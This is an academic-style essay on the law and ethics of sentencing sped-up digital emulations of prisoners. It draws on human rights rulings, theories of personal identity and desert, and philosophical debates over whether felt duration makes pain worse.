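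A government could also appeal to the definition's exception for suffering "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions", since a parliament could make thousand-year sentences lawful. Rodley (1997), then the UN's independent expert on torture, addressed this argument in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*. According to the Atlas of Torture, a small number of governments and lawyers had used it to defend corporal punishment prescribed by national law, and Rodley answered that the exception must refer to practices that the international community widely accepts as legitimate. On his reading, imprisonment qualifies if it meets basic international standards, but stoning, flogging and amputation do not.

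Rodley's reading prevents a state from legalising torture by passing a law. It also makes acceptance depend partly on what other countries already do, which is close to Roache's suspicion that "humane" largely means "familiar". The first country to speed up its prisoners would have trouble showing that the practice was widely accepted. It could reply that this was only imprisonment on a faster machine, and the outcome would then depend on whether the prison met the basic standards.

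### Which clock the rules would use

The United Nations sets out those standards in the Nelson Mandela Rules of 2015, which are guidance rather than a treaty. Under the third rule, prisons should not add to the suffering inherent in losing one's liberty, except as a side effect of justifiable separation or discipline. This rules out Roache's suggestion of special prisons where time would drag as much as possible, but it doesn't obviously rule out speeding up a digital mind.

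The Rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. They prohibit more than 15 consecutive days of it and don't allow a court to impose it as part of a sentence. They also require that every prisoner have a chance to complain each day. The drafters didn't have to say whether they meant days as the prisoner experiences them or days on an outside clock, but at k = 1,000,000 the two differ a millionfold. The table also includes the 25-year review of life sentences that European judges favour.

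| Limit | If the prisoner's time counts, it falls due after | If outside time counts, he waits |
|---|---|---|
| End of solitary confinement, 15 days | 1.3 seconds | about 41,000 years |
| Chance to complain, 1 day | 0.09 seconds | about 2,700 years |
| Review of a life sentence, 25 years | 13 minutes | 25 million years |

Limits on isolation exist because isolation harms the mind, and the harm depends on how much time the mind experiences. The limit must therefore be measured in the prisoner's time. If it were measured in outside time, a prison could make a prisoner experience forty thousand years alone without breaking the rule. But a limit measured in the prisoner's time would be reached after 1.3 seconds of outside time, so an inspector working at ordinary speed could never enforce it.

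The prisoner would also need human company at his own speed. Software that only looked like a warder would presumably not provide meaningful human contact, so the staff would have to be emulations of people, or something equally capable of friendship, and they would have to live through the centuries too. Giving one prisoner a warder around the clock for a thousand years would take 8,766,000 hours of work, or about 120 forty-year careers at 1,800 hours a year. Prisoners could share warders or keep each other company, but the state would still have to find people willing to spend their working lives in the machine.

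Family visits are harder still, because the family lives at normal speed. The Rules require regular contact with relatives and friends. If the prisoner slowed to normal speed for an hour's visit once a month, a thousand years would include 12,000 hours of visits. Even if his wife visited for eight hours every day, this would take her more than four years. A thousand-year sentence can therefore fit into a working day only if he almost never sees her.

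### The prospect of release

lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site, carries the full judgment in *Vinter and others v United Kingdom* (2013), the case that the three British murderers won against their whole life orders. The European Court of Human Rights did not object to life sentences as such, or to keeping dangerous people in prison until they die. It ruled that a life sentence is inhuman or degrading if the prisoner has no prospect of release and no possibility of review. Release only for the dying did not count. The court left the timing to each state, but saw clear support in other countries' practice and international law for a review within 25 years and at intervals after that.

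One of the court's reasons was that the grounds for holding somebody change. Punishment may be the main reason at the start and a much weaker one decades later, and only a review can establish whether this has happened. The British government had argued that the gravity of a crime never changes, so a prisoner whose crime deserved lifelong punishment had little to gain from a review. The court replied that without one he could never atone, whatever progress he made. It added that such a punishment grows with time: "the longer the prisoner lives, the longer his sentence." This remark seems to fit Roache's first proposal, to extend prisoners' lives. It is more alarming for emulations, which don't age, because a whole life order would have no natural end.

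A fixed term of a thousand years at k = 1,000,000 is formally not a life sentence, and the prisoner knows that he will be out by the evening. But he will experience a thousand years before then. He could reform completely in the first century and serve nine more for no purpose, which is what the court thought a review should prevent. Judge Power-Forde, who agreed with the majority, wrote that even people who have done terrible things keep "the right to hope" that they may one day have atoned. A release date a thousand years off seems too remote to satisfy her. The court also accepted that a grossly disproportionate sentence would be inhuman or degrading. It expected this to happen only on "rare and unique occasions", but a thousand-year sentence might well be one of them.

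In *Case of Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights later found no violation, although British law still set no fixed review date. According to *ECtHR* (2017), a summary of the ruling, the minister who can reduce a whole life sentence has to use that power in line with the European Convention on Human Rights. This gives some protection to someone who will be in prison for decades, but a sped-up prisoner who petitioned the minister 25 years into a 1,000-year sentence would finish the other 975 before the minister could reply.

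### What a mistake costs

Officials would make mistakes with sped-up prisoners as they do with others. They might load the wrong person, set the cell's temperature too low, or employ a sadistic guard. At k = 1,000,000, a one-hour delay in stopping the program would last about 114 years for the prisoner. Even if a technician noticed the fault and stopped the program in ten seconds, the prisoner would experience almost four months of it.

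The Convention against Torture requires a prompt investigation when there are reasonable grounds to suspect torture, and the Mandela Rules require officials to answer complaints without delay. No human office could respond promptly as the sped-up prisoner experiences time. Records would be of limited help, since an inspector would need a thousand years to watch a thousand years of footage at normal speed. The prison would have to rely on other software to detect problems, and a fault could affect that software as well.

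Pausing is a better safeguard, because a paused emulation experiences nothing during the delay. The state could run a prisoner for one subjective month, which takes 2.6 seconds, then stop the program while somebody read his complaints and checked his health. If each check took ten minutes, a thousand-year sentence would need 2,000 hours of checks and would finish in about 84 days. The prisoner would average about 4,400 times normal speed. Cruelty could last longer than a subjective month only if an inspector missed it, which is better than many ordinary prisons manage. The danger from errors inside the prison therefore comes from running the program without interruption, which a careful state could avoid by giving up most of the speed.

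Pauses protect an innocent man less well, because the evidence that clears him turns up in the outside world. A state could wait until his appeals were over before starting the program, since a sentence that takes hours can begin at any time. But if it kept him in custody during the wait, he would serve an ordinary prison term on top of the sped-up one. If it switched him off, he would lose years with his family, though he would not experience the wait. And some convictions are overturned only after decades. By then a sped-up prisoner, like O'Brien in *Star Trek*, would have served his whole sentence, and the court that cleared him could offer him only money and an apology.

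## Whether the prisoner would still be the offender

If a court sentences a murderer to a thousand years as an emulation, it might punish someone other than the murderer. The emulation might be a copy that remembers the murder while the man who committed it is alive somewhere else. Or it might start out as the murderer but change so much over the centuries that, in effect, someone else finishes the sentence.

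### Transferring, copying or killing

Roache thought that uploading a convict might transfer him to the computer, merely copy his brain activity, or, if the scan had to destroy his brain, kill him. The court would be punishing him only if the upload transferred him, and whether it did depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

In 1694 John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler whose souls swap bodies. *Is R2-D2 a person?*, in the London Review of Books, swaps their brains instead and supposes that the prince had already committed a murder. Most people would probably say the state should lock up the body that now has the prince's memories and character. But that body also has the prince's brain, whereas uploading a murderer transfers only information about his brain to the computer.

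Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, sets out the main theories of personal identity. On the standard psychological view, a later person is you if he, and nobody else alive at that time, is linked to you by a chain of memories, intentions and character traits. Physical views require continuity of the body or brain instead. On a third group of theories, identity is a further fact, such as having the same soul. These theories have different implications for the two kinds of scan.

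| | The scan destroys the brain | The scan leaves the brain intact |
|---|---|---|
| Physical view | The offender is dead and the emulation is someone new | The offender is still in his body and the emulation is someone new |
| Psychological view | The emulation is the offender | The man and the emulation have equal claims, so strictly neither is the offender |
| Soul view | The emulation is the offender only if it has his soul | Whichever has his soul is the offender |

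It is hard to believe that a man could stop being himself because somebody scanned him. The philosopher Robert Nozick avoided results like this by saying that you are whoever continues you most closely. After a harmless scan, that is presumably the man who still has your brain. If so, then even on a psychological view of identity, the prisoner who served thirty years in eleven days, while the murderer's body lay unconscious, was a new person and not the offender.

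A destructive scan avoids that problem. But if a physical view of personal identity is right, the scan amounts to the death penalty, which Roache had ruled out, and the program punished afterwards is innocent.

Roache doubted that philosophers would ever settle these questions but did not explain why. One good reason is that no experiment could decide between the theories, because the emulation would remember the murder and answer to the murderer's name whichever theory was true. Courts can usually ignore the problem because a defendant's mind and body stay together, so fingerprints are enough to identify him. Uploading separates them, so a court that must be sure it has the right person would need to know whether identity follows the mind or the body.

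### Punishing a copy

Suppose the scan leaves the murderer unharmed, and the state frees him and imprisons the emulation. The emulation has strong grounds for complaint, because it did not exist when the murder took place and has never hurt anyone. Its complaint relies on the principle that you can deserve punishment for an act only if you are the person who did it, which Pummer calls "Desert Requires Identity" and attributes to Locke. If this principle is right, the state has punished an innocent person and freed a guilty one.

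Pummer rejects the principle because of a case in which a drunk driver hits a repentant murderer. Surgeons put the two halves of the murderer's brain into two cloned bodies, and the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, each remember the murder. If only one half had survived, the person with it would have been the murderer and would have deserved punishment. As both survived, neither can be him, because one person cannot be two people. Pummer doesn't believe that Lefty could escape punishment through "a technicality involving the logic of identity". On his view, if anyone deserves punishment, then so do a wrongdoer's "continuers", the people who would each have been the wrongdoer if the others had not survived.

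This argument helps the state only if a psychological view of identity is right. On that view, the emulation would have been the murderer if he had died in the scan, so it counts as his continuer. On a physical view, it would not have been him even if he had died, because unlike Lefty, who has half of the murderer's brain, it has no part of that brain.

Remembering the crime isn't enough to deserve punishment either. Pummer imagines that Angela commits a murder while Barbara watches a sunset, and that a device then alters Barbara's mind until her memories and attitudes feel just like Angela's. He thinks Barbara deserves no punishment for the murder, because her memories have the wrong kind of cause. An emulation also gets its memories through a machine, but unlike Barbara, it had no life of its own before the machine gave it the murderer's memories. That seems a good reason to treat it more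 like Lefty. But there could be cases in between, where a device overwrites most, but not all, of an innocent person's mind.

Making several copies of an offender creates a problem for both sides. If only the person who acted can deserve punishment, a murderer could escape it by having his brain destructively scanned and two emulations made. On the standard psychological view, neither emulation would be him, so nobody would be left to punish. David Lewis's solution was to say that two people had shared one body all along, in which case both would have committed the murder. But then the number of murderers at the scene would depend on how many copies somebody made years later, which is strange.

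If every continuer inherits the offender's full desert, Lefty and Righty each deserve twenty years, for a total of forty. After ten rounds of division, 1,024 people together deserve 20,480 years of punishment for a single murder, although nobody has done anything else wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Pummer quotes, asked whether two such people should each serve twenty years or only ten. Pummer thinks ten is implausible, since Lefty would then deserve less merely because Righty happened to survive. He says luck can affect how much people suffer, but not how much they deserve to suffer. In his example, Satan would deserve no less punishment if he found a bunker where nobody could punish him.

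Pummer allows that someone who believes in desert might accept that copying an offender multiplies the number of people who deserve punishment. This is easier to accept when the copies are made by accident than when the state makes them, because the state could then create as many deserving prisoners as it liked. Under retributivism, the state should punish the guilty but has no reason to create more of them, so a retributivist who accepts the multiplication should want to forbid the copying.

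If the original is alive and in custody, it would be safest to leave the copy alone. At worst, a guilty copy would go unpunished while the original serves his sentence. Punishing the copy would risk punishing an innocent person, which the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought worse than letting ten guilty people escape. The police in "White Christmas" torment the copy even though they already have the original in custody.

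### Who finishes the sentence

Even a perfect transfer might not keep the same person in prison for a thousand years. In a passage from the Aeon interview quoted by HuffPost UK, Roache described the idea that a body that lives that long is "inhabited by a succession of persons". Someone who commits a crime at 40 might be "an entirely different person at 940", so it might be unfair to keep punishing him.

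In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) had worked out a version of this idea for ordinary lives. He distinguished two relations between a person at different times. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and it comes in degrees. Continuity needs only an unbroken chain of such links. A 940-year-old prisoner who remembers being 930, when he remembered being 920, and so on back to the crime, is continuous with the murderer even if he has forgotten the murder and shares none of the murderer's traits. On the standard psychological view, he is therefore the same person.

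Parfit suggested that how much punishment someone deserves might depend on connectedness instead. On this view, a convict who is only weakly connected to himself at the time of the crime deserves less punishment, and perhaps none if the connections are very weak. Parfit compared the later self to a sane accomplice, who deserves punishment according to how far he was involved. If the connections halved every fifty years, about a thousandth would remain after five centuries, and the person serving the second half of a thousand-year sentence would deserve almost none of it.

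Parfit did not claim to have proved this. He assumed, without defending it, that a morally important fact may matter less when it holds to a lesser degree, as we might owe less to a distant cousin than to a brother. A retributivist can answer that having killed someone is not a matter of degree. It is also unclear which connections count. Locke thought that people deserve no punishment for crimes they have forgotten, which the philosopher Peter Geach found "morally repugnant". Parfit agreed that forgetting did not seem enough and thought changes of character were more relevant.

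Such changes are also hard to judge. A commentary in *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* warns that our ideas about which traits are best can affect whether we think someone has stayed the same person. A change for the better may seem to preserve identity. If courts judged prisoners that way, they would perversely keep a reformed man in prison because he still seemed to be the offender, but might release one whom prison had made vicious because he seemed to be somebody else.

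The forward-looking aims of punishment mostly survive Parfit's argument. He pointed out that whether to reform or detain someone depends on what he is like now, and that deterrence depends on whether potential criminals care about their later selves. This makes the thousand-year sentence less frightening than it sounds, since a would-be murderer may see the prisoner nine centuries into it as a stranger and care little about him. According to *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment*, Parfit's later book *On What Matters* rejects desert altogether, along with the kind of responsibility that depends on free will.

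In *Punishing Wrongs from the Distant Past*, Douglas (2019) tries to resist the conclusion that people who committed crimes long ago should be punished less or not at all. He proposes that even if the state can't punish them for the original wrong, it may usually still punish them for later ones, such as a fugitive's failure to own up to his crime in the years since. This would not help justify the later centuries of a sped-up sentence, because the prisoner has been in custody the whole time.

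A state could try to keep the prisoner from changing too much by resetting him every thirty years to a recording made on his first day. Someone closely connected to the murderer would then serve each stretch. But nobody would have served more than thirty years, and each reset would erase three decades of his memories and any progress he had made.

### The prisoner changes and the court does not

In *Star Trek*'s "Hard Time", O'Brien's friends find him hard to recognise after what was for them a few hours. A murder victim's family would see a similarly sudden change. During an ordinary thirty-year sentence, they grow older too, and some of their anger may fade as the murderer changes. At k = 1,000,000, a prisoner who starts at nine in the morning has served three centuries by twenty to twelve. The family are still as angry as they were that morning, but the prisoner may have changed so much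 that little remains of the man who committed the murder.

In *Punishment and Transformation*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues against what she calls strict, long-term punishments. A strict sentence cannot be revised unless the prisoner turns out to be innocent. Lackey argues that people can change profoundly, and that punishment should respond to the evidence available at the time, including the prisoner's present beliefs, desires and remorse. A strict sentence excludes this evidence in advance, so she concludes that it is epistemically irrational.

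A retributivist might deny that a prisoner's later states of mind affect what he deserves. Lackey replies that courts already treat them as relevant, since judges give lighter sentences to defendants who show remorse at trial, sometimes decades after the crime. She asks why one man can't deserve different punishments at 19 and at 49 if two defendants with different attitudes to the same crime can. The comparison is somewhat weaker than it looks, because remorse at trial may count partly as evidence of what the defendant was like when he acted, and parole boards may care about remorse because it suggests that he is no longer dangerous. Even so, a judge who reduces a sentence for remorse at trial needs a reason to treat three hundred years of remorse as irrelevant.

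Lackey allows that retribution or deterrence may still be reasons to hold a reformed prisoner. She considers someone who commits a violent crime and at once takes a pill that transforms him, and suggests that a change brought about this way may count for less. A sped-up prisoner's reform could look just as sudden to people outside, because it takes only a morning of their time. But he would have reached it through centuries of experience, so by Lackey's test it should count as much as anyone else's.

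Her argument therefore applies fully to a sped-up prisoner, and it is stronger for a thousand-year sentence than for a thirty-year one because the prisoner has more time to change. Pausing the program for reviews would address her concern if the reviewers could shorten the sentence.

Lackey also argues that the people who punish may change. A New York judge testified that he had been prejudiced at a murder trial and that his own verdict should be set aside. Jeanne Bishop, whose sister was murdered along with her husband and unborn child, came to forgive the killer, David Biro. Speeding up a prisoner leaves the people outside no time for such changes. A review after 250 subjective years would put a greatly changed prisoner before the judge who had sentenced him a couple of hours earlier. Lackey suggests that learning of Bishop's forgiveness might help transform Biro, but a sped-up prisoner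 would finish his sentence before anyone had begun to forgive him. If the state wanted reviewers whose views had also had time to develop, it would have to pause him for years, which would defeat the purpose of speeding him up.

### Putting the sentence into a living brain

If the prisoner returned to his old biological brain, technicians would have to change it to match the emulation at the end of the sentence. They could compare the emulation's first day with its last and list every synapse that had strengthened, weakened, appeared or vanished. Then they would have to make the same changes in living tissue without damaging anything else. A machine that could adjust a million synapses a second would need more than three years to adjust all 100 trillion in a human brain, although many might not need it.

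Thirty years in prison change a man's habits, fears and temper as well as his memories. If the technicians wrote in only the memories, he would wake with the character of the man who went in and memories that didn't fit it.

Suppose the technicians copy everything from the prisoner's mind into the sleeping man. On a psychological view that counts the man who wakes as the prisoner, he has served the sentence, because the memories and intentions that connect him to the offender include those from prison. On a physical view, he slept through the sentence and was given another being's memories. Pummer's case of Barbara supports the physical view's verdict. If copying a murderer's memories into her doesn't make her guilty, copying a prisoner's memories into the sleeping man shouldn't mean that he has been punished. He may suffer from those memories for the rest of his life, but so might someone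 who had received implanted memories and served no time.

The state could instead switch off the emulation and wake the body unchanged. The man would remember lying down for the scan but none of the thirty years served, so someone would have to tell him about them. On a psychological view of identity, this would be close to killing the prisoner who served the sentence and releasing a man who shared his past up to the scan but had served none of it.

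The problem would be worse if the original had been awake and free during the eleven days, because returning the emulation to his brain would then merge two people with different recent lives. One answer Pummer considers is that the merged man deserves the average of what the two deserved before the merger. If each had deserved thirty years in prison and only the emulation had served them, the merged man would still deserve fifteen. Pummer also considers giving more weight to whichever deserves less, which would bring the figure below fifteen. But he limits these answers to people who are almost exactly alike, and after thirty years in prison the emulation might be too different from the man outside for the two to be merged into one mind.

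## What felt duration is, and whether it makes pain worse

An innocent copy can suffer as much as a guilty original, so we can ask how bad a fast emulation's suffering is without settling which one it is. At k = 1,000, one second of pain by the clock is about 17 minutes in the emulation's subjective time. This intuitively seems far worse than one second of a person's pain because it feels so much longer. The novelist Terry Pratchett wrote that the important thing about a life is not how long it is "but how long it seems".

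Mogensen quotes Pratchett's line to reject it. In his paper, published in Noûs in November 2025, he accepts that pain is worse the longer it lasts. He asks whether a pain that only feels longer, with the same intensity and length by the clock, is also worse. He concludes that nobody has explained what felt duration is in a way that would make it matter.

The answer matters beyond the ethics of digital prisons. Time tends to seem to pass slowly when people are in pain and quickly when they are enjoying themselves, so if felt duration is the right measure, an hour of agony outweighs an hour of equally intense happiness. Some philosophers already believe that it does, and felt duration would explain why. In the blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), Vacchablogga takes this asymmetry as support for pessimism, and also points out that if conscious AI systems ever deserve punishment, the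 choice of measure could determine whether a just sentence lasts seconds or years.

### Schukraft's case from animals

Jason Schukraft defended the idea of felt duration in a July 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research group that was trying to compare the welfare of different species. He suggests that some animals have more subjective moments per second than others, so the world looks to them like a film in slow motion.

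Schukraft argues by analogy with intensity. If the same electric shock hurts one animal more than another, its moral importance depends on how much it hurts, not on the strength of the current. He sees no reason to treat duration differently, so he measures how bad a pain is by multiplying its felt intensity by its felt duration. He leaves out cases in which time merely seems to drag. Nobody appears to move in slow motion on a boring day, so he doubts that a bored person has more subjective moments than usual. By this test, Roache's idea of making prison as monotonous as possible would not add to a prisoner's felt time.

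The best-known evidence that animals differ in how fast they process what they see comes from flickering lights. A light that flashes quickly enough looks steady, which for humans happens at about 60 flashes a second (60 Hz). The pied flycatcher, a small songbird, can see the flicker up to 146 Hz, and some insects have limits between 200 and 350 Hz. An assassin fly takes six to nine milliseconds to process an image and prepare to act on it, while the light receptors in a human eye need 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling.

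If felt duration simply followed these rates, a minute of pain would feel about 2.4 times as long to a flycatcher as to a person. In Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, Schukraft gives only a 40 per cent chance that the rates roughly track the experience of time, partly because they don't seem to match differences in how long subjects estimate that things last. Based on 13 measures, including reaction times, he thinks songbirds and honeybees have between 2 and 10 times as many subjective moments a second as humans. He puts the chance at about 70 per cent that some animals spend at least half their waking lives with their experience running at least twice as fast as that of others.

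Some of this uncertainty doesn't apply to an emulation, because whoever runs it sets its speed and doesn't have to infer it from tests with flickering lights. It is still uncertain whether the speed makes the emulation's pain worse.

Mogensen responds to the analogy between duration and intensity in a forum post, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. When someone touches a hot stove, the intensity of the pain matters, not the heat of the stove. Likewise, the duration of the pain matters, not how long the hand was on the stove. But an ordinary clock can time both the pain and the contact. For the analogy to support felt duration, Schukraft would have to distinguish how intense a pain is from how intense it seems, and Mogensen doubts that this distinction makes sense. He is right that the analogy doesn't favour felt duration, but it doesn't favour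 clock time either.

### Thinking faster than the world moves

Mogensen looks at theories of what felt duration is to find out whether it matters. Ordinary reports of it are a poor guide. The psychologist John Wearden and his colleagues suspect that people who say time flew have often just looked at a clock and found it later than they expected. If so, they were surprised at how much time had passed but didn't feel it passing quickly during the event.

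Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips each defend a theory that Mogensen calls cognitivism. It holds that people are aware of their own thoughts as well as events around them, and that time feels slow when they do an unusual amount of thinking during an event. The theory is meant to explain why time can seem to slow down in accidents. Most of the survivors Noyes and Kletti interviewed for a 1977 study said their thoughts had sped up, and one said this made their own movements seem extremely slow. Phillips thinks people notice the speed of their thoughts directly, while Arstila thinks they notice it through what they can do, such as how quickly they react or shift their attention. In either version, frightened people need not see more detail than usual, which fits the results of the free-fall experiment.

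Mogensen finds the theory plausible but doesn't see why felt duration would matter if the theory is true. Suppose somebody's hand hurts for ten seconds with constant intensity while her thoughts race. If we ask only whether it is worse to be in pain while thinking quickly, without mentioning felt duration, the answer seems to be no. Racing thoughts can make pain worse by making it more intense, for example if she dwells on it or expects a catastrophe. But Mogensen is comparing two pains of equal intensity.

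One might object that describing pain as nerve cells firing would also make it seem unimportant, although pain obviously matters. Cognitivism might hide the importance of the speed of thought in the same way. Mogensen replies that cognitivism explains felt duration in terms of conscious thoughts, which, unlike nerve cells firing, people can observe in themselves, so if the speed of thought still seems unimportant, we have some reason to think that it is.

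His example works well for accidents, where the thoughts speed up but the pain doesn't. In an emulation, whatever produces the pain speeds up too. If a wound throbs ten times in ten seconds, at k = 1,000 the emulation feels 10,000 throbs in ten seconds of clock time. So someone could agree that racing thoughts don't make a pain worse and still believe the emulation suffers more than a person in those ten seconds. If the prison ran at the same speed as the emulation, time would not seem slow to it, so a cognitivist who says it has more felt time must compare how much it thinks per clock second with how much a brain does.

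Such comparisons are difficult between species. Mogensen likens them to deciding whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. An emulation has the same kinds of thoughts as the brain it came from, so comparing those two is much easier. Cognitivism also explains nothing about the flycatcher, whose advantage is in seeing, not thinking.

### Experience as a series of frames

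Carla Merino-Rajme's theory might account for the flycatcher. She proposed in 2014 that conscious experience comes in separate frames, a little like those of a film. Each frame presents a short stretch of time and counts as one unit of felt duration, so the more frames an event fills, the longer it feels. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer had a similar idea in the nineteenth century.

Some experiments suggest that vision works this way. In films, a wheel can seem to turn backwards because it makes slightly less than a full turn between frames. People sometimes see the same illusion when they look directly at a spinning disc in steady light, as though their eyes were also taking separate pictures.

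In a 2020 study, Michael Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of vertical lines, some with a small sideways offset. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When the researchers used three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the first two cancelled out, but the third did not combine with the second, although it came only 160 milliseconds later. This result makes more sense if the brain processes a batch of about 450 milliseconds and then starts a new one. If it were always blending whatever had arrived in the past 450 milliseconds, the second and third offsets should have combined.

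Other researchers connect the frames with the brain's alpha rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second. Giovanna Mioni and colleagues used a weak electric current to speed up or slow down this rhythm, which changed people's judgements of duration. This is evidence only about judged duration. The studies also suggest very different frame rates. Batches of 450 milliseconds would give about two frames a second, the alpha rhythm about ten, and flicker-fusion about sixty. Perhaps each reflects a different process, but then it isn't clear which frames to count. A 2018 review by Peter White found the evidence for frames unpersuasive in general.

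Even if experience comes in frames, it doesn't follow that more frames make pain worse. One reason to think they do is that each painful frame is a unit of pain. Mogensen objects that a conscious mind could exist without frames, its experience flowing continuously. He sees only three ways to count such a mind's experiences, and he rejects all three. If it has no separate experiences, a minute of its pain counts for nothing. If it has infinitely many, any pain it has is infinitely worse than any of ours. And if each unbroken period of consciousness is a single experience, eight hours of pain are no worse for it than one second.

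So Mogensen looks for another reason why extra frames might matter. One possibility is that they reveal peaks in pain that would otherwise blur together. Suppose a pain's badness is the square of its intensity, so that intense pain is disproportionately bad. Now suppose a pain alternates rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8. A mind with slow frames feels a steady 5, which has a badness of 25. A mind with faster frames feels both levels, with badnesses of 4 and 64, for an average of 34, which is about a third worse. But nobody knows whether slow frames average pain in this way, and the explanation doesn't apply to a steady pain. It also gives no reason to think that speeding up an emulation makes its pain worse. The peaks speed up with the frames, so the emulation feels exactly as much detail at k = 1,000 as at normal speed.

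### The limit on closing the gaps

People might instead be unconscious between frames. Pain would then come in short bursts, and a mind whose bursts were closer together would spend more of each minute in pain. People might not notice the gaps. Each burst might present the state of the body over the past fraction of a second, and if these periods overlapped, the pain would seem continuous.

If each burst of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, pain fills x/(x + y) of the time. Closing the gaps completely makes it fill all of the time. The most that this can multiply the pain by is therefore:

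*(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x*

If the bursts and gaps are equally long, pain fills half of the time, so it can at most double. The table shows other cases, assuming ten bursts a second.

| Each burst, x | Each gap, y | Share of the time in pain | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 50 ms | a half | 2 times |
| 10 ms | 90 ms | a tenth | 10 times |
| 1 ms | 99 ms | a hundredth | 100 times |
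| 0.0001 ms | 99.9999 ms | a millionth | 1,000,000 times |

A millionfold increase is possible only if pain that seems continuous to an ordinary person fills just a millionth of the time. If the rest of experience is the same, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day is conscious for less than six hundredths of a second a day, or about 28 minutes in eighty years. Each burst in the last row would also last only a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, whereas a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. Nobody knows what x and y are, or whether there are gaps at all. Mogensen points out that Herzog's results show only that the content of experience changes in steps. The brain might hold each frame until the next one replaces it, as a modern screen does.

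The formula also assumes that the bursts stay the same length while the gaps shrink. Mogensen says he knows of no reason to believe this. For an emulation, there is good reason to doubt it, because running a program k times faster ordinarily shortens everything in it. If both bursts and gaps shrink by a factor of k, pain fills the same share of each clock second, and speeding up the emulation does not increase the pain.

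The effect on pain might depend on how the operator speeds up the computer. A reader of Mogensen's post noted that raising a processor's clock speed doesn't make signals move faster through the chip. It only shortens the wait before the next signals are sent. If the emulation feels pain only while signals are moving, a higher clock speed shortens the gaps between bursts of pain without shortening the bursts, until no gaps remain. A given sequence of painful steps would then contain the same total pain at any clock speed, spread over a shorter or longer period. A chip whose signals travelled faster would shorten the bursts too.

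In any case, the explanation doesn't support felt duration. A pain with smaller gaps would be worse because it filled more clock time, and Mogensen considers this the proposal's most important weakness. Anyone who believes in gaps can still measure pain by the clock, as long as they leave out the gaps.

Michael St. Jules, commenting on Mogensen's post, suggested avoiding the limit by counting the frames, because if they are instantaneous they have no length to measure. Twice as many painful frames would then be twice as much pain, with no maximum. Mogensen found this interesting and said he would have to think more about it. He agreed that measuring by clock time would wrongly give such pains no duration, and compared the puzzle to events that have a probability of zero but can still happen.

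St. Jules admitted that nerve impulses take time, so it is hard to say which instant would be the frame. The steps of a computer program also take time. His proposal does not solve the problem of continuous minds either, because they have no frames to count. He accepted that there might be no fact about how to weigh their pain against the pain of minds with instantaneous frames. Still, if frames are instantaneous, the limit of 1 + y/x does not apply, and an emulation at k = 1,000,000 might have a million times as much pain in each clock second.

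### Lee's doubts about measuring processing

Perhaps we could measure felt duration by the amount of processing instead of by frames. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee argues in *Subjective Duration* (2013) that experience has no built-in felt duration for extra processing to increase, but he also explains why the idea is appealing. Suppose you have to spend an hour in constant pain, and somebody offers to double the speed of your brain just before the pain starts. Intuitively, you should refuse, because the hour would be like two hours of pain.

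Felt duration doesn't rise and fall with information processing as this idea requires. Closing your eyes greatly reduces the information reaching your mind, but time doesn't speed up. Hearing can separate events that are much closer together than sight can, yet time doesn't feel slower in hearing than in sight. The brain may use its rate of processing to estimate how much time has passed, as an hourglass uses sand. Lee argues that this would make processing a cause of felt duration, not the same thing. A conscious mind with no way of keeping time could process plenty of information without anything feeling long or short.

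Lee also doubts that the whole mind has a single felt time. When people see or hear a series of identical stimuli interrupted by a different one, the odd one seems to last longer. If their whole experience stretched at that moment, a light flickering in the background should appear to slow down. Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman tested this with an odd sound and found that the flicker looked no slower.

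Lee then imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly, who each have five minutes of pain at the same constant intensity. Time passes faster for Quickly. On Lee's view, a long experience is only a series of very short ones and has no further feeling of its own. Each moment of Quickly's pain can be paired with a moment of Slowly's that hurts exactly as much, so the pains themselves do not differ. Slowly may have more thoughts during the five minutes and may remember the pain as longer, but these are differences in his thoughts and memories, not in his pain.

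The same reasoning applies to pains of different lengths. Every moment in a five-minute pain can be paired with one in a fifteen-minute pain of the same intensity, so on Lee's view the two pains also feel alike. The only felt duration left is how long a pain later seems to have lasted. Lee recognises that this is strange, since a drug that made an operation seem short in memory would hardly make the pain less bad. This impression of length may also change over time, and somebody too disoriented by pain may not form one at all. Lee accepts these consequences and says we may have to rethink how we compare amounts of pain, which would affect almost every theory of welfare.

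Lee's account of experience, if right, weakens the argument in Vacchablogga's post. Vacchablogga argues that experiences that are exactly alike to undergo must be equally bad, which would imply that five minutes of pain are as bad as ten minutes during which time seems to pass twice as fast. But on Lee's account, the same principle also implies that five minutes of steady pain are as bad as fifteen for the same ordinary person, with no change in how fast time seems to pass, and most people would reject the principle rather than accept that.

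Lee denies that the amount of processing in an emulation shows how long its pain felt at the time. We can still count the steps in the emulation's program. A thousand years of its mental life contain far more processing than one year does, and the emulation would remember them as longer.

### The subject view

The most detailed reply to Mogensen is *The Subject in Subjective Time* (Kalish 2024), a thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in response to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper. No reply to the final version appears to have been published as of October 2026.

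Kalish rejects the frame theory by imagining a woman whose frames speed up while her thinking stays at its usual pace. If her experience sped up with the frames, it would run ahead of her thoughts, and she could experience a conversation before she had taken part in it. Since this is absurd, Kalish concludes that extra frames could only make her experience more detailed, and that felt duration must depend on the speed of thought, as cognitivists say.

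But Kalish thinks Mogensen was considering the wrong thoughts. Suppose someone speeds up your thoughts one at a time. At first you would feel that your mind was racing, but at some point the world would start to look slow. Kalish suggests that the change has then reached the thoughts that "are you", the part of your mind that has the experiences. If you imagine speeding up only the other thoughts, you can easily agree that racing thoughts don't make pain worse.

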